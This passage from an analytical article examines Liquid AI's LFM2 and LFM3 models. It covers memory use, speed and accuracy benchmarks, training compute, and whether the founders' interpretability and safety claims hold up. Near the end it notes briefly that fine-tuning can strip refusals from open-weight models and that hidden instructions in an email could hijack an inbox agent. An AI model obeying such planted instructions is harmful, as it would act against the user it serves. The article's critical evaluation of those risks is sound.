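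2 × 8 × 64 × 2 bytes = 2,048 bytes per token and layer

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, each attention layer needs 64 MiB of memory, so the six attention layers need 384 MiB. If all 16 layers used attention, they would need 1,024 MiB. The ten convolution layers store data for only the last two tokens, which takes about 80 KiB in total.

A saving of more than 600 MiB matters on a phone, but LFM2's cache still grows with every token, so it would be wrong to call it "near-constant". Grouped-query attention, which many ordinary transformers also use, saves even more. Without it, each of the model's 32 attention heads would need its own keys and values, and the cache would be four times as large.

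Liquid AI ran both the speed and accuracy tests itself. It timed the models on a Samsung Galaxy S25, using only the phone's main processor and weights compressed to 4 bits. Prefill is the stage that processes the prompt, and decode is the stage that generates the answer.

| | LFM2-1.2B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1K prompt (tokens/s) | 335 | 229 | 377 | 140 |
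| Prefill, 4K prompt (tokens/s) | 222 | 130 | 295 | 98 |
| Decode after 1K (tokens/s) | 69.8 | 54.6 | 67.5 | 39.7 |
| Decode after 4K (tokens/s) | 55.5 | 37.8 | 67.1 | 26.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.23% | 46.60% | 40.08% | 59.11% |
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 42.40% | 25.00% | 43.40% | 70.00% |
| Training tokens | 11 trillion | 9 trillion | 2 trillion | 36 trillion |

At these speeds, LFM2-1.2B would take about 20 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt and generate 100 tokens, compared with 34 seconds for Llama-3.2-1B and 15 seconds for Google's Gemma-3-1B. On the AMD laptop, Llama processed short prompts slightly faster than LFM2, and Gemma beat LFM2 on all four speed measures.

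Gemma is faster than LFM2, which undercuts the title of Liquid AI's launch post, *Introducing LFM2: The Fastest On-Device Foundation Models on the Market*. The post's claim of up to twice the speed was a comparison with Qwen3, a slower rival. LFM2's strength is its combination of speed and accuracy. Gemma is much weaker on knowledge, and Qwen3-1.7B is better at mathematics but takes more than twice as long. Differences in training data probably account for part of the accuracy gaps, so the gaps are not a clean test of the architecture.

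LFM3 is built for longer texts. By Liquid AI's measurements, LFM3-1.7B is as fast per parameter as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25% faster per parameter with 8,000 tokens in context. But it has about 40% more parameters, so it is probably still a little slower overall at that length.

These figures are a poor guide to efficiency in data centres, where one chip serves many users at once. Liquid AI does not claim that LFM2's design is the best for that use.

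Most published measurements come from Liquid AI. Its model card for *LFM2.5-VL-3B*, which handles images and text, lists 228 tokens per second on an Apple M5 Max laptop chip and 116 on an AMD one, in under 3.3 GB of memory. LabIndex's *LFM2 (Liquid Foundation Models 2)* cites an outside test of an older model, LFM2-24B, by Artificial Analysis, which measured 239 tokens per second, the third-fastest result in its ranking. The model scored only 10 on the firm's Intelligence Index. Comparable outside tests of LFM2.5 and LFM3 on phones would be more useful but seem to be scarce.

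### The cost of training

In 2023 the founders promised AI at a "fraction of the cost". There is decent evidence that their models are cheaper to run, but much less that they are cheaper to train. Liquid AI trained LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 per parameter. That is more than LFM2-1.2B (about 9,000), Llama-3.2-1B (about 7,500) and Gemma-3-1B (about 2,000), but less than Qwen3-1.7B (about 21,000).

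Multiplying parameters by training tokens gives a rough estimate of the computation used in training. By this measure, LFM2-1.2B took slightly more than Llama-3.2-1B and more than six times as much as Gemma-3-1B. LFM3-1.7B took almost three times as much as LFM2-1.2B. LFM2 learned to imitate the predictions of an unreleased 7-billion-parameter LFM1 model as well as the training text, and producing those predictions took additional computation.

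Long training takes a lot of compute, but it is a sensible choice for a small model because it happens once and every user gets a better model that still takes little compute to run. Liquid AI reported that LFM2 trained three times as fast as its predecessor, LFM1, but that figure doesn't compare it with a transformer. STAR offers a fairer test, in which each model trained on 40 billion tokens. Its billion-parameter design predicted text slightly better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 5.7 against 5.9 (lower is better). The Mamba hybrid also reached 5.7, so the advantage was not specific to Liquid AI's design.

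Even so, the company's total computing needs are modest, in large part because its models are small. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that it had released more than 50 models with about 1,000 graphics processors of its own.

### What LFM3 can do for its size

Liquid AI compared LFM3-1.7B with several larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has almost six times as many parameters:

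| Benchmark | LFM3-1.7B | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveClaw (agent tasks) | 45.60 | 14.70 | 35.77 |
| AutomationBench (business apps) | 41.29 | 0.94 | 15.10 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 73.03 | 60.48 | 48.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 43.40 | 18.00 | 51.20 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 63.37 | 57.78 | 80.40 |
| RULER at 128K (long texts) | 65.50 | 61.15 | 87.11 |

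LFM3 does better at following instructions and using other software, and Qwen does better at science, programming and long texts. This is roughly as expected for a small model with intensive specialised training, since knowledge takes up parameters. Search helps to make up for the limited knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, LFM3 scored 7.17 without tools and 13.90 with them, while Qwen scored 16.41 and 17.50.

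The long-text result gives reason to doubt that LFM3 can effectively use its full advertised context window of 256,000 tokens. In 2024 Liquid AI applied a common rule that a model uses a given length effectively only if it scores above 85.6 on RULER at that length. At half its maximum length, LFM3 scores well below that, while Qwen passes.

Training probably explains more of LFM3's progress than the new layers do. The AutomationBench score rose from 0.94 to 41.29, far more than one would expect from replacing a few convolutions with sliding-window attention. Liquid AI also trained LFM3 specifically to work inside agent software and gave it many more examples of agents completing tasks and calling tools.

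## Whether the technology is more interpretable and safer

The founders first called their technology interpretable when it was a network of 19 neurons that steered a car. They later said the same about language models with billions of parameters, which is a much stronger claim with much less evidence behind it.

### What the founders have said

In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. He added that "achieving this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models". *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the announcement by Rus's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, also gave simplicity as the reason people could understand the system. A year later, Zewe's *These neural networks know what they’re doing* (2021) quoted Hasani as saying that the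 networks reason causally, so "we can know and point out how they function and make decisions". He called this essential for safety-critical uses.

The founders extended the claim to AI in general when they started the company. In a 2023 TechCrunch interview that MIT News excerpts, Hasani promised "explainable" models for both specialised and generative AI, and called the accountability and safety of large models "of paramount importance".

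Hasani made his strongest claim on 18 April 2024, on a panel at the MIT Media Lab. The panel was part of Imagination in Action's summit *Forging the Future of Business with AI*, whose programme gives the date, and Forbes published the video. Hasani said that larger and larger systems built from liquid neural networks are "always fully understandable", and that liquid foundation models, which the company had not yet released, would come with this explainability. Amini credited the networks' adaptability with "some nice explainability features". Rus, who led the discussion, said that in safety-critical applications "we cannot have AI that makes mistakes". Lechner was absent, but he was the lead author of the 2020 driving paper, whose title claims "auditable autonomy".

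The 2024 claim is hard to reconcile with Hasani's 2020 statement that people could understand the network because it was small.

By 2026 Liquid AI's marketing had moved away from interpretability and safety, without amounting to a retraction of its earlier claims. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that the company's mission was efficient general-purpose AI at every scale, and the programme's long list of topics includes neither interpretability nor safety. The highlights of the company's LFM3 launch post are about capability, speed and ease of customisation.

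### Five properties that the claims run together

The founders' statements mix at least five properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others:

- It has few enough parts for a person to inspect them all.
- Mathematicians can prove limits on its behaviour, as the LTC's stability theorems do.
- It bases its decisions on the right causes, such as the edge of the road and not the bushes beside it.
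- It keeps working in conditions that were absent from its training data.
- It refuses harmful requests.

Only the first and third have much to do with interpretability. Robustness concerns performance, and even a complete black box can be robust. Refusal doesn't apply to a driving network, whose only task is steering.

To get from the early research to safer products, the founders need an argument with roughly three premises:

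1. People can inspect small liquid networks and understand their decisions.
2. Liquid foundation models inherit whatever makes this possible.
3. Systems that people can inspect are safer.

The first premise is partly true, and the second is where the argument breaks down.

### The 19-neuron driver

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, trained a network to keep a car in its lane using camera images. Ordinary convolutional layers reduce each image to 32 numerical features. A neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparse, worm-inspired circuit of LTC neurons, then turns them into a steering command. The circuit has only 19 neurons and 253 connections, so the researchers could plot the activity of every neuron along the road and see which responded to left or right turns.

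But the 19 neurons are a small part of the system, which Lechner said has 75,000 trainable parameters. If each neuron and each connection has about five parameters, the circuit has roughly 1,400, or less than 2% of the total. The rest are in the convolutional layers that process the images. A researcher can follow what a neuron does with a feature, but this doesn't explain how those layers produced the feature from a picture.

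The team also reported that the network focused on the right parts of the image, the horizon and the edges of the road. The evidence is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's internal activity. According to the project's archive on GitHub, the researchers calculated how similar the maps remained as they added more noise to the images. This measures whether the focus is stable, but a stable focus can still be on the wrong part of the image. Hasani told Zewe that the focus on the road was "a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it". The mapping method was also designed for convolutional layers, so the maps mostly describe the image-processing part of the system and provide little information about the 19 neurons.

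The driving results are about performance. An LSTM made the smallest errors on recorded driving but drove poorly once the researchers disturbed its input, and the NCP handled the disturbance better. However, no model trained on public roads, including the NCP, drove well on the test track, which was narrower and had no lane markings. The team had to retrain every model on recordings from the track.

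### A direct test of interpretability

Hasani and Rus later took part in a study that measured interpretability, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained six kinds of small network with similar numbers of neurons. For each neuron they built a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that predicts the neuron's activity from the state of the robot. Fewer and shorter rules mean a simpler explanation. An earlier study by other researchers found that people understand such rules faster when there are fewer of them, but Wang and colleagues did not test their own explanations on people.

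With a simulated running robot, the NCP did best, needing 3.94 rules per neuron while the other five networks needed 5.62 to 6.00. One of its neurons followed the rhythm of the robot's gait, and another became most active when the robot was about to trip. An engineer could monitor the second neuron for early warning of a fall. This is the best evidence for the first premise, because it connects understanding one neuron to preventing a failure.

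The driving task was less favourable. The GRU had the simplest explanations at 3.88 rules per neuron, followed by the NCP at 4.12. The CfC was last at 5.50, and it had the longest rules in both tasks. The advantage is therefore limited to the NCP, which has sparse wiring and LTC neurons, and doesn't extend to liquid networks in general.

### Do liquid networks find the right causes?

Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, tried to explain the driving network's focus. They showed that the LTC equation has the form of a "dynamic causal model", a tool that neuroscientists use to study how brain regions affect each other:

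dx/dt = (A + I·B)·x + C·I

Here x is the state of the neurons and I is the input. A describes how the neurons affect each other, B how the input changes those effects, and C how the input acts on the neurons directly. The proof shows that an LTC has terms that act as B and C, so the model can represent an outside intervention.

This result is weaker than the word "causal" suggests. It shows that the equation can represent causes, but not that training will make it represent the right ones. Vorbach and colleagues contrast the LTC with a neural ODE whose equation has no input term, and which could hardly represent an outside intervention. Many other recurrent networks have an input term, and one with a standard tanh function would also have non-zero B and C.

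They then tested the idea on simulated drones that had to reach a red cube. In their saliency maps, only the NCP focused on the cube. However, it completed just 24 of 50 flights, against 20 for the CT-GRU, 12 for the LSTM and 9 for a network based on neural ODEs. If the maps are a good guide to what each network had learned, focusing on the target helped surprisingly little.

### Drones in unfamiliar places

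The evidence for robustness is stronger. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a human pilot's flights in a forest. They had each network fly a real drone towards a red camping chair about 10 metres away. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres and kept the chair in the centre of its view for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 attempts in each of four places. The last was a brick patio, where the researchers had put out other chairs, some red, as distractions.

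| Successful flights | Training forest | Another part of the forest | Campus lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CfC's lead in the unfamiliar places is too large to be luck. In a further test with ten flights at each distance, it succeeded nine times from 20 metres and twice from 30, while the LSTM failed every time. But Chahine and colleagues overstate the result when they write that this robustness is exclusive to liquid networks, since the LSTM beat the NCP on the lawn. The comparison also left out large pretrained models, because they were too slow for the drone's computer.

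A follow-up, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024), suggests that training data matters as much as the type of network. The researchers trained drones in computer-rendered copies of real scenes. In a simulated task with two targets in a row, the best liquid network reached an average of 1.72 targets and the LSTM 1.04. A liquid network trained on images at a fixed rate of nine per second reached only 1.00. In real flights indoors, the best liquid network found a single target 75% of the time, and two others found it 55% of the time.

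The two drone studies are good evidence that small liquid networks can work well outside their training conditions, but success rates don't show how a network makes its decisions. A network can also be robust without being easy to interpret. The CfC was the most robust network in the 2023 flights, but it had the most complicated explanations in the driving task of Wang and colleagues.

### Do the products inherit any of this?

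The driving circuit was easy to inspect because it had few neurons, sparse wiring and LTC equations. Liquid foundation models have none of these. LFM3-1.7B has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the whole driving system. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that the company counts parameters in the same sense as for any GPT. The LTC's stability theorems don't apply to these models either.

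The hybrid design may make LFM3 slightly easier to interpret. If the model uses a detail from ten pages earlier, the global attention layers must be mainly responsible for carrying it forward, because the other layers reach only a short distance back. Researchers therefore know which layers to examine, though not what the model's internal numbers mean. Open weights also help, because anyone can examine them with the tools already used on transformers.

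Liquid AI doesn't appear to have made interpretability a priority. Its research page, *Liquid Labs*, lists about 30 papers, and judging by their titles and summaries, none investigates how an LFM arrives at its answers. Two come fairly close. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* introduces a measure of how much memory a model actually uses, mainly to improve training. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, which Lechner co-authored, is about getting language models to predict whether they will succeed at a task. With a reliable prediction, a user would know when to distrust an answer, but not why the model gave it. The founders' claim that such systems are "always fully understandable" would need direct evidence. The company's list has none, though outside researchers may have studied LFMs in more depth.

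### Would an inspectable model be safer?

The third premise is plausible, but inspection improves safety only if it reveals a fault and someone can then correct it or stop the system, as with the neuron that responded to tripping. People could completely understand a model that still helps with any request, however harmful. A language model can also do harm in ways that a steering network can't, such as stating falsehoods or misusing a person's email account. It therefore makes more sense to test the products directly, and some results are available.

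#### Harmful requests

Liquid AI reported that its speech model, LFM2-Audio, scored 98.85 on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, which corresponds to 514 refusals. This is a good score, but the test is easy because its requests are blunt, and a determined user would disguise them or keep trying. Developers teach models to refuse after the initial training, by showing them examples or rewarding refusals, and nothing in a gated convolution distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one. The score therefore almost certainly comes from training rather than the model's architecture.

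This kind of safety is also fragile in open-weight models, because fine-tuning can weaken or remove refusals. Liquid AI advertises that customers can fine-tune any LFM3 model on a single graphics processor.

#### False statements

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. LFM3-1.7B answered 7.07% of the public questions correctly, and its "non-hallucination" score was 92.93%. The second figure sounds like 93% accuracy, but it is the share of the questions it did not get right on which it avoided giving a wrong answer. The published scores imply the following:

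| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7% | 7% | 86% | 52% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 9% | 42% | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16% | 73% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 41% | 46% | 24% |

LFM3 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than its predecessor but was much better at declining those it couldn't answer. This is progress, especially for a model that can look up the answer with a search tool. Still, almost half of the answers it gave were wrong.

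At the 2024 panel, Hasani proposed fixing false statements by changing the architecture. He called a model trained to predict the next token a "hallucination engine" and said that transformers were hard to correct because they have no internal feedback. He said Liquid AI's technology would supply that feedback at scale, as in the brain. This mechanism can't explain LFM3's improvement, because the model's convolutions and attention layers aren't recurrent and it was also trained to predict the next token. The new layers might have helped in some other way, but training is the more likely cause. To find out, someone would have to train LFM3 and a transformer on the same data.

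#### Endless repetition

Small reasoning models sometimes repeat a passage until they reach their length limit. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes these loops to three causes: the model uses common words such as "Wait" or "So" when it is uncertain, each repetition makes the next more likely, and the usual settings favour the most probable word.

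To reduce loops, the company first collects answers in which a passage of at least 60 characters occurs four or more times. It finds the token that began the first repeat and takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions. It then trains the model to prefer those alternatives at that point while changing as little else as possible. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the share of answers with loops on hard mathematics and programming prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. This 86% reduction is close to the "up to 90%" that the company advertises.

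This is a useful fix for a common fault, and it comes entirely from training. The diagnosis also used the model's output probabilities, which developers can read from any language model, so it needed no special insight into liquid networks.

### Safety documents

Many developers release a model with a system card, a report on its risks and safety tests. Some also have a policy stating which risks would lead them to delay a release. Liquid AI's research page lists neither, though the page is mainly a list of papers and such documents could be elsewhere. The long benchmark table in the LFM3 launch post covers agents, programming, knowledge and long texts but not harmful requests.

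The table also does not include a test of whether a malicious message can take control of an agent. Liquid AI suggests using LFM3 to sort a user's inbox, manage a calendar and run dozens of agents in the background. An email with hidden instructions could endanger such a user more than a harmful request would, and a high AdvBench score gives little information about that risk.
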